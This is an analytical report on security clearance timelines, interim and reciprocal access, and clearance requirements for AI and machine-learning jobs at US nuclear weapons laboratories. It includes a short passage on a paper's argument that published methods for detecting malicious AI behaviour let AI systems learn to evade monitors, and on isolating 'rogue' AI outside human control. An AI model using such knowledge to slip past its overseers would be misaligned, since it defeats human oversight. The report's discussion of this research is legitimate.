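Reporting only the fastest 90 percent of cases goes back to a standard Congress set in 2004. The Performance Accountability Council dropped the practice in its report for April to June 2026 and now averages all cases, on the grounds that this gives longer but more realistic times. The council's *FY2023 Q4 Personnel Vetting* had already announced new metrics, which were due to be fully in use by fiscal 2025.

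For two quarters the Council has given investigation times on both measures:

| Investigations | Fastest 90 percent (days) | All cases (days) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret level, January–March 2026 | 90 | 108 | 20% |
| Top Secret level, April–June 2026 | 67 | 82 | 22% |
| Secret level, January–March 2026 | 51 | 61 | 20% |
| Secret level, April–June 2026 | 49 | 57 | 16% |

Adding about a fifth to an old investigation figure therefore gives a fair estimate of the figure under the new measure. Nothing comparable exists for adjudication or end-to-end times, where the same adjustment may be badly wrong. In the ten-case example, counting everyone raises the average investigation time by 20 percent but slightly lowers the average adjudication time, from 40 days to 38.

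Comparing the old and new figures directly can mislead, because the old ones exclude the slowest 10 percent of cases and the new ones include them. In the last quarter of fiscal 2024, the fastest 90 percent of defense contractor cases averaged 249 days for a Top Secret clearance and 138 for a Secret one. ClearanceJobs reported from the September 2026 meeting that all cases averaged 243 and 197 days. The six-day drop in the Top Secret average could therefore understate a considerable improvement, and some of the 59-day increase in the Secret average must come from the new measure.

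Figures that use the same measure can also differ because they cover different periods. The Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026) reported the fastest investigations in over a decade, with Top Secret-level cases taking 57 days by the end of March 2026. The same agency's average for the full quarter was 90 days, or 108 with every case included.

### The goals, and DOE's claim to have met them

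The government replaced its timeliness goals when it changed how it measures clearance times. The new goals are much stricter because they allow less time and agencies can no longer leave out their slowest cases.

| Goal | Old (fastest 90 percent) | New (all cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret-level investigation | 80 days | 45 days |
| Secret-level investigation | 40 days | 15 days |
| Top Secret level, end to end | 114 days | 75 days |

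*Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony to Congress by the GAO director responsible for this work, is the source for the old end-to-end goal. The new end-to-end goal for Secret-level cases is 40 days. These goals can change, since *50 U.S.C. § 3352h* requires the government to publish new timeliness standards and review them at least every five years.

Whether an agency meets its goals now depends heavily on which set is used. In April to June 2026, DCSA's Top Secret-level investigations met the old goal, at 67 days against a goal of 80, but missed the new one, at 82 days against a goal of 45. Secret-level investigations missed both goals, and their all-case average of 57 days was nearly four times the new goal. The Council had called the new goals "aspirational" in 2023.

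DOE said at the May 2025 meeting, when the old goals still applied, that it had met its investigation and adjudication goals. Its own slides contradict this for investigations, showing that Q investigations had taken well over the 80 days allowed and that L investigations had averaged 77 and 73 days against a goal of 40. DCSA's calculation error doesn't help explain the claim, because even the published averages were far over the goal.

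Other evidence from the time makes the claim even less likely. As Czyz testified, agencies across the government had not met the investigation goals for either level since 2021, and the average Top Secret clearance took 92 days longer than the end-to-end goal in early 2025. DCSA's director said at the meeting transcribed in NISPPAC (2025) that the agency's personnel security work had fallen short of the required standards for two years.

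The claim is more plausible for adjudication, the phase DOE controls. In those quarters, DOE adjudicated Q cases in 20 and 21 days and L cases in 10 and 14 days. The old goals allowed 34 days for initiation and adjudication together at the Top Secret level. The minutes give no numbers, so the official may have been speaking mainly about DOE's own part of the process or had other targets in mind.

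## Rules and practice on starting work before a clearance is granted

DOE's rules let a weapons laboratory put a new hire to work before the clearance decision, as long as the work is unclassified. The new hire needs an interim clearance to see classified information before that decision, and DOE reserves interim clearances for exceptional cases. Someone who already holds a Top Secret clearance can often get a Q clearance within weeks. How much a machine learning researcher who has never held a clearance can contribute in the first few months depends mostly on how much useful unclassified work the laboratory has.

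| Route | Who decides | Time | Classified work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Q or L | DOE's personnel security office | No public figures | Yes, with gaps |
| Preliminary determination | The agency | 24 days on average, Top Secret level, government-wide | No |
| Reciprocity from Top Secret to Q | DOE's personnel security office | Five working days, plus any wait for old files or new checks | Yes |
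| Uncleared start | The laboratory | Soon after a manager approves a badge | No |

### Interim access

The government-wide policy on interim clearances is Security Executive Agent Directive 8, ODNI's *Temporary Eligibility* (2020). It covers temporary access to classified information, temporary access above the level of an existing clearance, and one-time access. DOE implemented the directive through a memorandum from the Secretary dated 14 June 2021. A year later DOE replaced the memorandum with its current personnel security order, 472.2A, and the detailed rules are now in an attachment to that order. The order remained in place after DOE's August 2026 changes, but these were only the first phase of an overhaul, covering about 58 directives, according to Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026). The rules on interim access could still change.

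The Department of Energy (DOE) allows interim access for laboratory staff "only under exceptional circumstances". Applicants may not request it themselves, so a manager must. The federal head of the DOE office concerned must approve the request in writing, with a justification that an operation or project essential to a DOE programme would suffer serious delay or interference without the early access, and that the laboratory cannot get a qualified person who already holds the clearance. The second point is probably the harder one to justify for a typical machine learning hire, because the laboratory would have to explain why none of its cleared staff could do the work, though it would have a better case for a specialist with a rare skill.

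DOE's personnel security office then reviews the applicant's Standard Form 86 and any existing security file. If it finds any information of security concern, it must refuse interim access and process the case normally. This standard is stricter than the one for the clearance itself, which adjudicators can grant despite a concern after weighing it. For example, an applicant with an unfiled tax return or close relatives abroad might be refused interim access in the first month and still receive a Q clearance in the fifth.

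For an interim L, the office also needs proof of citizenship and a clean FBI fingerprint check. An interim Q requires those plus an FBI name check and a search of the National Crime Information Center, a police database. The full investigation must already be under way on an expedited basis. Slow name checks were among the causes of the 2025 delays, so an interim Q request made that spring might have waited in the same queue as an ordinary one.

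Under the rules, interim access can include Restricted Data, and even early access to special nuclear material is allowed. The Atomic Energy Act normally requires an investigation before anyone sees Restricted Data, which may be why DOE treats interim access as exceptional. The more practical limit is on the weapon data that NNSA sorts into Sigma categories. The office that controls this data has sole discretion over whether to show it to someone with an interim clearance. The same applies to intelligence sources, cryptographic information and special access programmes. A researcher could therefore hold an interim Q and still be unable to see the design data the project needs.

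DOE can also cancel an interim clearance as soon as a concern comes up, and the researcher cannot appeal. The laboratory must then cut off access at once, which could halt work described in the original request as essential and impossible to assign to anyone else. DOE continues to adjudicate the full clearance in the meantime.

There seem to be no public figures on how many interim clearances DOE grants or how long they take. DOE could produce a count, because it must record each one in the national clearance databases. The wording of the rules suggests that interim clearances are uncommon. So does the *Requirements and Policies Manual* at Berkeley Lab, which is outside the weapons programme. The manual allows interim requests only in "specific, mission-critical situations".

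Defense contractors work under the same directive, but their employees face fewer conditions. According to *Interim Security Clearance*, a guide from the job board ClearedJobs.Net, usually the employer sponsors the new hire and submits the paperwork, and the granting authority gives temporary access if the hire is a US citizen and the file contains no adverse information. DOE requires both conditions, plus a showing that an essential project would otherwise suffer and that no cleared person is available.

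A job-board guide is weak evidence of how often defense contractors' staff get interim Secret clearances. But if the guide describes normal practice correctly, the laboratories' faster processing is less of an advantage than it looks. In late 2025, a defense applicant with a clean record could have been reading Secret documents for much of the 156-day wait, while most L applicants at Los Alamos would not have read any during their shorter wait.

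Interim clearances at defense contractors also limit what staff can see. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), contractor staff need a final clearance to see communications security information, such as material on encryption equipment. The exception is that an interim Top Secret clearance is enough for this information at the Secret and Confidential levels.

Two other kinds of temporary access in the DOE order are of little use to a new hire. An employee with an L can get Q-level access for up to 180 days for an urgent need that DOE does not expect to recur. The access covers only specified information and requires supervision by a fully cleared colleague. DOE must refuse any request meant to get around the normal process, such as one from a laboratory that cleared a researcher for an L first because it takes less time than a Q.

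One-time access lasts at most a year and is for people whose expertise is of special value to the government. A laboratory could use it to consult an outside expert about a single classified problem, but may not use it to fill a job that needs a clearance. The expert normally may not use classified computers, which would rule out most machine learning work.

### Preliminary determinations

A preliminary determination is an early decision that lets someone begin work. The agency bases it on a first look at the sources most likely to reveal a problem. The Performance Accountability Council reported that these decisions took an average of 11 days at the Secret level and 24 days at the Top Secret level from April to June 2026. The Top Secret average has stayed between 17 and 28 days since the summer of 2024, while the wait for the full clearance rose above 200 days and then fell.

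Thirteen agencies issued more than 144,000 favourable preliminary determinations in 2025. The Performance Accountability Council estimated that these let people start work an average of 132 days sooner, and concluded that most people's wait is much shorter than the end-to-end figures.

That conclusion probably does not apply to the weapons laboratories. The Council does not name the thirteen agencies or give separate figures for DOE or for contractor staff. More importantly, a preliminary determination lets an agency bring someone on board before vetting is finished, which laboratory employees may not need because a contractor can already employ people without a clearance. To see classified data, a researcher at Los Alamos or Livermore needs an interim or final clearance, and a preliminary determination is neither. The 24-day average therefore does not measure how long a new researcher waits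 to start classified work.

### Reciprocity

A final Top Secret clearance supports a Q, and a final Secret clearance supports an L, according to the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. Someone with a Secret clearance who needs a Q must go through the more extensive investigation.

If a machine learning researcher at a defense contractor has a Top Secret clearance based on an investigation finished three years ago and accepts a job at Livermore, the laboratory must still request a clearance from DOE. The researcher needs a negative drug test taken no more than 90 days before that request, but normally does not have to fill in a new Standard Form 86, repeat the fingerprints or undergo another investigation. DOE's office looks up the existing clearance in the national databases and confirms that the old investigation was thorough enough for a Q clearance. It may also ask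 what has changed in the researcher's life since the last form.

DOE's five-day limit does not cover additional checks, the wait for an old file, or the laboratory's own hiring steps, so the whole process could take several weeks even when DOE meets its deadline. If the laboratory starts early enough and all goes well, this route can allow a researcher to begin classified work in the first week.

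The principle behind this is an old one. Under the Department of Energy's *Reciprocity Checklist* (2013), officials could not ask a clearance holder for a new questionnaire, read the old investigation or begin new checks unless an exception applied. One exception was a Top Secret investigation more than seven years old. The current order has several exceptions of its own:

- DOE need not accept an interim clearance, so a defense contractor employee who has one gains little from it when moving to a laboratory.
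- It need not accept a clearance that another agency granted with a condition attached, or one where new information has raised a concern.
- It cannot extend access to Restricted Data to someone whom the Bond Amendment disqualifies, unless it grants a waiver. A person who has served a year in prison might hold a Top Secret clearance and still need this waiver for a Q.

In the first two situations, an investigation less than seven years old can save time. DOE obtains the old questionnaire and file, and if the questionnaire contains no adverse information, it adjudicates the case without a new investigation. DOE can use an older investigation only if the person has been under continuous vetting since.

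According to NNSA's clearance page, the applicant must also be employed and hold an active clearance with another federal agency, which leaves little room for a long break between jobs. Former holders of a Department of Energy (DOE) clearance have more time. If they gave it up less than 24 months ago for an ordinary reason such as changing jobs, and their investigation is less than seven years old, DOE can reapprove it after a new questionnaire, a drug test and database checks. For example, a researcher who left Los Alamos for an AI company could return a year and a half later without another full investigation.

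Moving between DOE sites is simpler still, because a clearance from one DOE office is valid throughout the department. However, Berkeley Lab asks for transfer requests at least 30 days before the person's start date.

Reciprocity gives a laboratory a reason to prefer candidates who are already cleared. DOE forbids contractors to require applicants to hold a DOE clearance, and its standard wording for job advertisements mentions only a background investigation after selection. But a 2024 notice from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory listed an active Q or Top Secret clearance, together with access to intelligence information. If Livermore meant this as a condition of applying, it appears to conflict with the DOE rule. The notice also shows that Livermore regarded the two clearances as interchangeable for that job.

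Reciprocity is most useful to the laboratories when they recruit from defense contractors and other agencies. It does not help them compete with AI companies for people who have never held a clearance.

### Starting on unclassified work

Sandia National Laboratories routinely gives new hires uncleared access while they wait for a clearance. According to its *Request Access for a Member of the Workforce*, a clearance request also authorizes the applicant for uncleared access and, if necessary, a badge. Someone who needs only uncleared access requires just a manager's approval, and Sandia says access then comes quickly.

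Sandia's rules also suggest that much of its clearance process runs after the first day of work. Sandia National Laboratories' *The DOE Personnel Clearance Process* gives new employees three working days from signing in to provide proof of citizenship, and the laboratory does not process clearances for employees who are off its payroll. If Sandia applies this to people who have accepted an offer but not yet started, a doctoral student who accepts in January and starts in June would not begin the wait for a Q clearance until June. At the average processing speed of late 2025, the student would spend about the first 20 weeks of the job on unclassified work.

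Los Alamos also employs people without clearances, some of them permanently. The laboratory's *Uncleared Personal Identity Verification (UPIV)* sets out the checks for jobs that need no clearance but need access for more than 179 days. The employee fills in a shorter questionnaire, Standard Form 85, and undergoes a Tier 1 investigation, the most basic kind. The access can include buildings, computer systems and remote connections to NNSA networks, so an uncleared researcher can have a normal computer account for unclassified work. If the decision goes against the employee, Los Alamos immediately takes back the badge and cuts off the account.

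People whose jobs require a clearance go through the Q or L process instead of these checks. But an employee can start in a job that doesn't require a clearance and apply for one later if the work changes or they move to a job that needs it. This lets a machine learning researcher who is unsure about classified work try the laboratory without first going through a full investigation.

Los Alamos says in a job notice, *Sigma Processor and Verifier (Security Specialist 1)*, that federal law bars citizens of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia from its facilities unless they are lawful permanent residents. The law covers all national security laboratories, including Livermore and Sandia. A Chinese citizen on a student visa therefore cannot do even unclassified work on site, while one with a green card may enter but is still ineligible for a clearance.

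Uncleared employees can enter some restricted areas with an escort, though escorting takes considerable staff time. At Los Alamos the escort must hold the clearance for the area, check that the person is eligible to enter, and make sure the person wears a valid badge throughout. A laboratory may find this worthwhile for a meeting or a tour of an experiment, but it works poorly for someone who needs to be at a desk in the area every day, and it does not allow the employee to see anything classified. DOE also forbids laboratories to request clearances merely to avoid escorting people.

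How much a machine learning researcher can do under these conditions depends on the project. If the data and results are unclassified, the researcher can do the whole job from the first week. On a classified project, the researcher may be able to write training code and test methods on public or synthetic data, while cleared colleagues handle the weapons data. But a model that performs well on the substitute data may fail on the classified data, and the researcher can neither look at the failures nor read a classified explanation of them. If the hard part of the job is the data itself, the researcher may have little to do beyond training and reading.

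Until the clearance is granted, the laboratory pays a full salary to a researcher who can do only part of the job, and DOE may eventually refuse the clearance. The researcher could then lose the job, because DOE does not require the laboratory to find other work for someone without a clearance.

ClearanceJobs' *Working on Unclassified Work While Waiting for Clearance to Be Adjudicated* (2026) describes a candidate whom a national laboratory had offered a job that required a Q clearance, with unclassified work available during the wait. The candidate had privacy concerns about the investigation and asked whether they could stay on unclassified work permanently. This is a single anonymous account that does not name the laboratory, but it fits Sandia's written procedure. ClearanceJobs says employers commonly offer such early work if they have any, and that it gives new hires a chance to get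 to know their colleagues and show what they can do.

### Clearing students and postdocs early

A laboratory could avoid most of the delay by clearing promising students while they do open research and hiring them when they graduate. However, DOE bans clearing people before they need a clearance, so a laboratory can do this only for students who have a specific classified task, not for those it just hopes to hire later.

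Los Alamos National Laboratory has cleared students for specific tasks in the past. According to its *EES Student Handbook*, a guide for earth science students archived in 2009, the group leader had to start the process for any student whose work required a clearance. An L clearance could take several months and a Q clearance longer. There seem to be no public data on how many students or postdocs the weapons laboratories clear today.

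Starting work before a clearance is granted works poorly for summer interns. A 12-week internship lasts 84 days, less than the average wait for either a Q or an L clearance in late 2025. DOE must also stop an investigation as soon as it learns that the person no longer needs the clearance, so an intern who leaves in August before the investigation is finished would probably have to start again.

Students who receive the clearance before they leave can return to cleared work much more easily. If they are due to return to a cleared job with the same contractor within 90 days, DOE can let them keep it. If they return within 24 months, they can apply for reapproval on the same terms as other former holders. A student who spends a year at Livermore on a project with a classified component, goes back to university to finish a doctorate and returns 18 months later could therefore be cleared again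 fairly quickly. Postdoctoral appointments suit this better than internships because they usually last long enough for the clearance to arrive. For both, the laboratory needs to identify the classified part of the project at the beginning.

A government-wide policy may offer a little more flexibility. The Director of National Intelligence, acting as Security Executive Agent, has told agencies that certain contractors may request a few more clearances than a contract needs, for purposes that include business development. The limit for each contract is two employees or 2 percent of the clearances it requires, whichever is greater. A contract requiring 10,000 clearances would allow 200 extra, easily enough for a laboratory's machine learning recruits for a year. But the policy also forbids contractors to use these requests to build a reserve of cleared employees, and DOE's own ban still applies.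 A laboratory that wanted to clear researchers ahead of need would first have to persuade DOE that the policy covers them.

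## Job notices and programme documents: which AI safety roles need a clearance

Most of the permanent AI jobs that the weapons laboratories advertise eventually require a Q clearance, but few require one on the first day. In a sample of 16 recent notices for AI and machine learning jobs, three required no clearance, seven required the new hire to obtain a Q after selection, two required an active clearance from the start, and four were unclear. Only six of the 16 were for AI safety roles, meaning jobs that involve testing, interpreting or securing AI systems, or making them reliable. One of those six required no clearance.

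Whether a job needs a clearance usually depends on the data or computer network it uses. The AI methods are mostly public, so a researcher may be able to do the same kind of work without a clearance on one project but need a Q clearance on another.

### Sixteen job notices

The most obvious AI safety job at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory needs no clearance. *Machine Learning*, the laboratory's notice for a postdoctoral researcher, describes projects on AI safety and security, and on making models for chemistry and materials science more trustworthy. The researcher publishes papers and works with universities and companies. Livermore requires only a background check, and only if the assignment lasts more than 179 days in a calendar year. The August 2025 version of the notice, *Machine Learning* (2025), adds that the job does not require US citizenship. The same terms apply to a second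 Livermore postdoc, *Bridging AI with Scientific Simulations* (2025).

The third open job is at Sandia National Laboratories, in a department that works on the electric grid. *Postdoctoral Appointee* describes research on using AI to improve security and says that the position "does not currently require" a clearance, but that this could change after hiring. A job-site copy, *Postdoctoral Appointee* (2026), dates the notice to April 2026.

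All three open jobs are postdocs, but another postdoc job at Sandia is not open. Its notice, *Postdoctoral Appointee* (2025), covers AI modelling, including interpretability and the safety of AI systems while they run. The November 2025 copy of the notice lists the ability to obtain access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), intelligence information that needs a further approval on top of a Q or Top Secret clearance.

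The other four safety roles lead to a Q. Three are at Los Alamos:

- The *Research Engineer (Scientist 1/2)* builds and evaluates prototypes based on large language models for the Trustworthy and Reliable AI Laboratory, a team whose customers include intelligence agencies.
- The *AI/ML Trustworthiness and Simulation Credibility Scientist 3/4* checks machine learning used in physics simulations.
- The *AI R&D Science/Engineering Project Leader 1* manages projects on AI and catastrophic threats. Applicants must be able and willing to obtain both a Q and SCI access, but need neither when they apply.

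Sandia National Laboratories likewise asks for the ability to obtain a Q in a notice for a senior job on secure AI algorithms.

Livermore's general machine learning jobs follow the same pattern. The laboratory anticipates a Q clearance for a *Machine Learning Software Developer* (2026) and an *Energy Resilience Data Scientist* (2026), and a Q clearance with SCI access for a *Research Scientist* (2026) in computer vision. It asks for an active Q or Top Secret clearance for a *Senior Computer Scientist* (2026) and an *Applied Statistics Researcher* (2025).

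In the remaining notices, the laboratories mention an active clearance but don't make clear whether the job requires one. Los Alamos lists one as desirable for the *Senior Director National Security Artificial Intelligence (NSAI)* and apparently for an *AI Application Developer (Software Developer 1)*. Sandia National Laboratories lists one for a cybersecurity AI researcher.

The table covers all 16 notices, with the six AI safety roles first. Nine have dates, from August 2025 to May 2026.

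| Laboratory | Job | Date | Clearance | US citizenship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore | Postdoc, AI safety and security | Aug 2025, reposted later | None | Not required |
| Sandia | Postdoc, AI modelling | Nov 2025 | Ability to obtain SCI listed | Unclear |
| Sandia | Secure AI algorithms | Undated | Q later | Required |
| Los Alamos | Engineer, trustworthy AI | Undated | Q and SCI later; active clearance desired | Required |
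| Los Alamos | AI trustworthiness in simulation | Undated | Q later | Required |
| Los Alamos | Project leader, AI and catastrophic threats | Undated | Q and SCI later; active clearances desired | Required |
| Livermore | Postdoc, AI and simulation | Oct 2025 | None | Not required |
| Sandia | Postdoc, AI for security | Apr 2026 | None at present | No general requirement |
| Livermore | Machine learning developer | May 2026 | Q later | Required |
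| Livermore | Computer vision scientist | May 2026 | Q and SCI later | Required |
| Livermore | Energy data scientist | Apr 2026 | Q later | Required |
| Livermore | Senior computer scientist | May 2026 | Active Q or Top Secret | Required |
| Livermore | Applied statistician | Sep 2025 | Active Q or Top Secret | Required |
| Los Alamos | Senior director, national security AI | Undated | Active Q desired | Unclear |
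| Los Alamos | AI application developer | Undated | Active Q apparently desired | Unclear |
| Sandia | Cybersecurity AI researcher | Undated | Active Q or Top Secret listed | Unclear |

At Livermore, the type of appointment is a better guide than the subject to whether a job needs a clearance. Neither of the two postdoc positions needs one, but all five other jobs do, including the one on energy resilience.

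The two Livermore notices asking for an active clearance also settle whether similar wording in the laboratory's 2024 notice made a clearance a condition. Livermore put "Active Security Clearance Required" in the title of the statistics notice, so it evidently meant the clearance as a condition. Livermore may believe this complies with DOE's ban on requiring a DOE clearance, because it also accepts a Top Secret clearance from another agency.

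### What the notices cannot show

Some of the wording is standard text that a laboratory pastes into many notices. All three Los Alamos safety notices contain the same paragraph on the Q clearance, including a stray full stop in the middle of a sentence. In the simulation notice, this paragraph requires a Q clearance, but the list of qualifications describes the ability to obtain one only as "desired". The group may be willing to hire a non-citizen for the open part of its work, or perhaps nobody checked that the two passages agreed.

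It is also unclear why the energy job would need a Q clearance. Its holder may work with classified information about weaknesses in the power grid, or Livermore may anticipate a Q for nearly all its career engineering staff. The laboratory doesn't have to justify the clearance to DOE until later, so a notice is better evidence that the laboratory expects a clearance than that the work requires one.

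The notices also give little information about timing. A "Q later" job could offer a year of useful unclassified work or leave the new hire with almost nothing to do until the clearance arrives. The 16 notices are a small sample found through searches, several of them on job boards, so the proportions could be quite different in a full list of the laboratories' vacancies.

### Four kinds of AI work

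Programme documents help where the job notices are vague, because they describe the data and computers the work uses. The table shows what makes a clearance necessary in four kinds of work.

| Work | What triggers a clearance | Can the laboratory split the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability research on an open-weight model, on an unclassified machine | Nothing in the task, but sometimes the building | No need |
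| Testing a commercial model for nuclear weapons knowledge | The expert knowledge used to judge the answers | Yes, once cleared experts have written a version they can share |
| Checking the reliability of AI used in weapons simulation | Weapon design data, and models trained on it | Partly: methods can be open, final checks cannot |
| Running a company's model on a classified network | The network | Only the work done before installation |

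### Interpretability research on an open-weight model

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. They can do the whole job without a clearance if they work on an unclassified computer and study an open-weight model, one whose learned parameters anyone can download, because neither the model nor the method is secret. Livermore's AI safety postdoc position comes close to this case, since the laboratory counts explainable AI as relevant experience and expects the researcher to publish.

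Livermore warns applicants for this postdoc that their duties may still take them into a Limited Area, a security area where staff may not carry phones, fitness trackers or wireless headphones. If the interpretability team had its offices in such an area, an uncleared member might need an escort even to do unclassified work. The simplest solution is to put the team's offices elsewhere. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the think tank CSIS, describes a similar division in the laboratories' computing, in which classified weapons systems run on closed networks while AI training and scientific modelling often take place in less restricted environments.

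Access to large computers is a more practical limit. Los Alamos installed Venado, an AI supercomputer, in 2024 and used it for open research in fields such as materials science and disease treatment, then moved it to a classified network in 2025. Uncleared staff will eventually get a new machine, Vision. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reserves it for unclassified work and expects it to match the AI capabilities of its sister machine, Mission. The laboratory originally expected Vision to be running in 2027. *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) puts full deployment of the two systems in 2027 and 2028. Each of their graphics processors should deliver more than 12 times the AI performance of one of Venado's. Until Vision arrives, researchers without a clearance may have to work with smaller models than their cleared colleagues can use.

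Open interpretability research can also turn into classified work, because the legal definition of Restricted Data makes no exception for computer-generated text. A researcher studying what an open model had learned about weapons could therefore create classified material on an unclassified machine, and would need to move that part of the project to a classified system before starting it.

Some staff at Los Alamos would like to keep more safety research secret for a different reason. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) point out in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that developers train AI on public text, which includes the methods people use to detect malicious AI behaviour. They compare this to handing an adversary one's war plans. If the laboratories accepted this argument, research on monitoring AI systems that can now be published could require a clearance, even though it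 is unrelated to weapon design.

The same paper proposes an isolated computer for studying "rogue" AI, meaning AI outside human control. Unlike a classified network, the computer would be isolated to contain the AI rather than to protect secrets, so the isolation alone would not require clearances, and a laboratory could build such a machine for open research. But Generous and colleagues want it as part of a defense programme with stronger secrecy, so its staff would probably need clearances.

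### Testing a commercial model for nuclear weapons knowledge

Checking a commercial model's answers about weapon design can be classified work, even though anyone can use the model. To decide whether an answer is correct, an evaluator needs to know the correct answer, which may be Restricted Data. The evaluator's marks could also reveal that data, because anyone who read them would learn which of the model's answers were right. The questions, transcripts and scores may therefore all need protection.

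NNSA and the AI company Anthropic divided such a project. NNSA began testing the company's models in April 2024, starting with Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The tests examined whether someone could misuse the models to help develop weapons. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model, one of the most capable then available, in a top secret environment.

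Anthropic says that after a year of testing in a secure environment, NNSA gave it a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from an ordinary one about energy, medicine or policy. The company says NNSA wrote the list at a classification level its team could receive, and that the team used it to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into the two groups.

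NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial test prompts from examples NNSA had supplied. NNSA checked whether the classifier's results matched the intended labels, and Anthropic made corrections and repeated the test. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. Those figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. Harmful conversations are rare in real use, so the overall accuracy is a poor guide to how the classifier would perform outside the test.

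When Anthropic applied the classifier to real conversations, the classifier wrongly flagged some about news from the Middle East. A further step, which reviews flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. Anthropic could find and deal with this problem without a nuclear weapons expert because nothing in a chat about the news is classified.

A laboratory could divide the work in the same way. A machine learning researcher waiting for a Q clearance could build classifiers, write testing software and measure error rates, while cleared colleagues wrote the sensitive questions and judged the answers. But the open work depends on the classified work, and in this case about a year of testing came before the two sides began building the classifier. A researcher hired at the start of such a project might have received a clearance before there was any open work to do.

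Other AI risk testing need not involve Restricted Data. In 2024 Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a study with OpenAI on the use of AI in biology and set up an AI Risks and Threat Assessments Group. According to OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), the two organisations developed tests of how scientists can safely use AI systems in a laboratory. Nuclear secrecy law does not cover biology, so a researcher on such a study would need a clearance only if the study used information classified for other reasons, such as intelligence about a foreign weapons programme.

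The Los Alamos project leader's team evaluates and develops AI in connection with nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber threats, and its sponsors include intelligence agencies. Someone who moves between these projects needs access to the most sensitive of them, which probably explains why Los Alamos asks for both a Q clearance and SCI access even though parts of the work may be unclassified.

The government is also expanding this testing beyond the weapons laboratories. In May 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. The new agreements allow but do not require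 testing in classified environments, and people from across the government can take part.

### Checking the reliability of AI used in weapons simulation

The United States has relied on computer simulation to assess its nuclear weapons since it stopped underground testing in 1992. The laboratories now want to speed up these simulations with machine learning. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2023) sets out a plan for NNSA and the three weapons laboratories. One of the plan's main tools is the surrogate model, which is trained to imitate a slow physics simulation. Some surrogates have run up to a thousand times faster with only a limited loss of accuracy, which would let designers try many more options.

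Checking a surrogate is harder than checking most commercial AI because the laboratories have few full-scale experiments and a limited set of old underground tests to compare it with. They have to establish whether the software solves its equations correctly, whether the results match experiments, and how large the errors could be. They sometimes also need to explain why a model made a particular prediction. Until they can do this, Ahrens and colleagues would restrict AI to validated solutions or keep a person involved in high-consequence decisions.

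These roles need a clearance because of the data they involve, and warhead design data requires a Q clearance. A model trained on such data probably needs the same protection, since it may reproduce some of it. The 2023 strategy also included a plan to train language models further on classified documents, to produce an assistant for weapons designers, particularly new hires learning about earlier designs. An evaluator would have to compare the assistant's answers with the classified documents to find out whether it makes things up.

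Uncleared staff also cannot use the biggest computers for this work. Livermore moved its El Capitan supercomputer, which all three weapons laboratories share, to classified operations. A Livermore official told AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, that El Capitan was also useful for exploring how AI could speed up the laboratory's work, although AI was not the main reason for buying it.

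Much of the research can still be open. The strategy calls for the laboratories to create public challenge problems and simplified programs that resemble NNSA's real ones, for universities and companies to work on. At Los Alamos, the scientist who assesses AI in simulations studies turbulence, shock waves, the strength of materials and the detonation of explosives, and can publish in journals. A new hire could use an unclassified turbulence problem to develop a method for estimating a surrogate's errors, then give the method to cleared colleagues to try on weapons data.

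Good results on turbulence do not show that a weapons model is reliable, so someone with a Q clearance has to run the final check and explain any failure. A researcher who mainly wants to explain such failures may find the unclassified work less interesting than the classified work.

Recruitment notices suggest that the laboratories divide some of this work. The Los Alamos group responsible for AI in nuclear deterrence advertised for a *Senior Artificial Intelligence Research Scientist (Scientist 4)* to develop trustworthy AI methods. A related notice, *Artificial Intelligence Research Scientist (Scientist 2/3)*, offered a choice of Los Alamos or Ann Arbor, Michigan, depending on the candidate's preference and "project fit". The choice suggests that at least some projects do not depend on the weapons site, although work in Ann Arbor may still be classified.

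Sandia National Laboratories has advertised for a researcher in AI credibility, who would develop assurance cases and tests for foundation models. An assurance case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is fit for a particular use. Sandia could publish a general method for building one, but the case for a specific weapons tool would contain test results on classified data, and only cleared staff could write or review that part.

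### Running a company's model on a classified network

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on the Venado computer for researchers from the three weapons laboratories (OpenAI, *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, 2025). By August Venado was on a classified network and running OpenAI's o3 model, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). The planned uses include studying how plutonium ages and checking that safeguards against biological threats work.

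Anyone who works with o3 on Venado needs a clearance because the system is built to hold classified information, even if their questions are ones they could ask o3 at home. This applies to the engineers who maintain the model as well as the physicists who use it. A safety researcher would need access to the system even to test the model with harmless questions.

Before the laboratory installs a model, an uncleared researcher can test the same version on an unclassified computer, measure how often it gets physics problems wrong, and write the software for later checks. After installation, the researcher cannot see what people ask the model or how it responds. If it gives bad advice about plutonium, a cleared person must diagnose the problem and, if possible, describe it in an unclassified form before anyone else can help.

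AI companies normally learn about misuse and mistakes by examining their users' conversations, but most of their employees could not examine conversations from a classified network. OpenAI dealt with this partly by promising a selective review of the proposed uses of its model and advice on AI safety from researchers with security clearances. Some AI safety jobs at private companies therefore also require a clearance, and the laboratories may have to compete with their own suppliers for the few safety researchers who already have one.

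Generous and colleagues want closer partnerships of this kind. They say the government can make little use of the most powerful models for important defense work, mainly because it lacks suitable computers and its rules and purchasing are slow. They do not list clearances among the main obstacles.

### Requirements that come from the site

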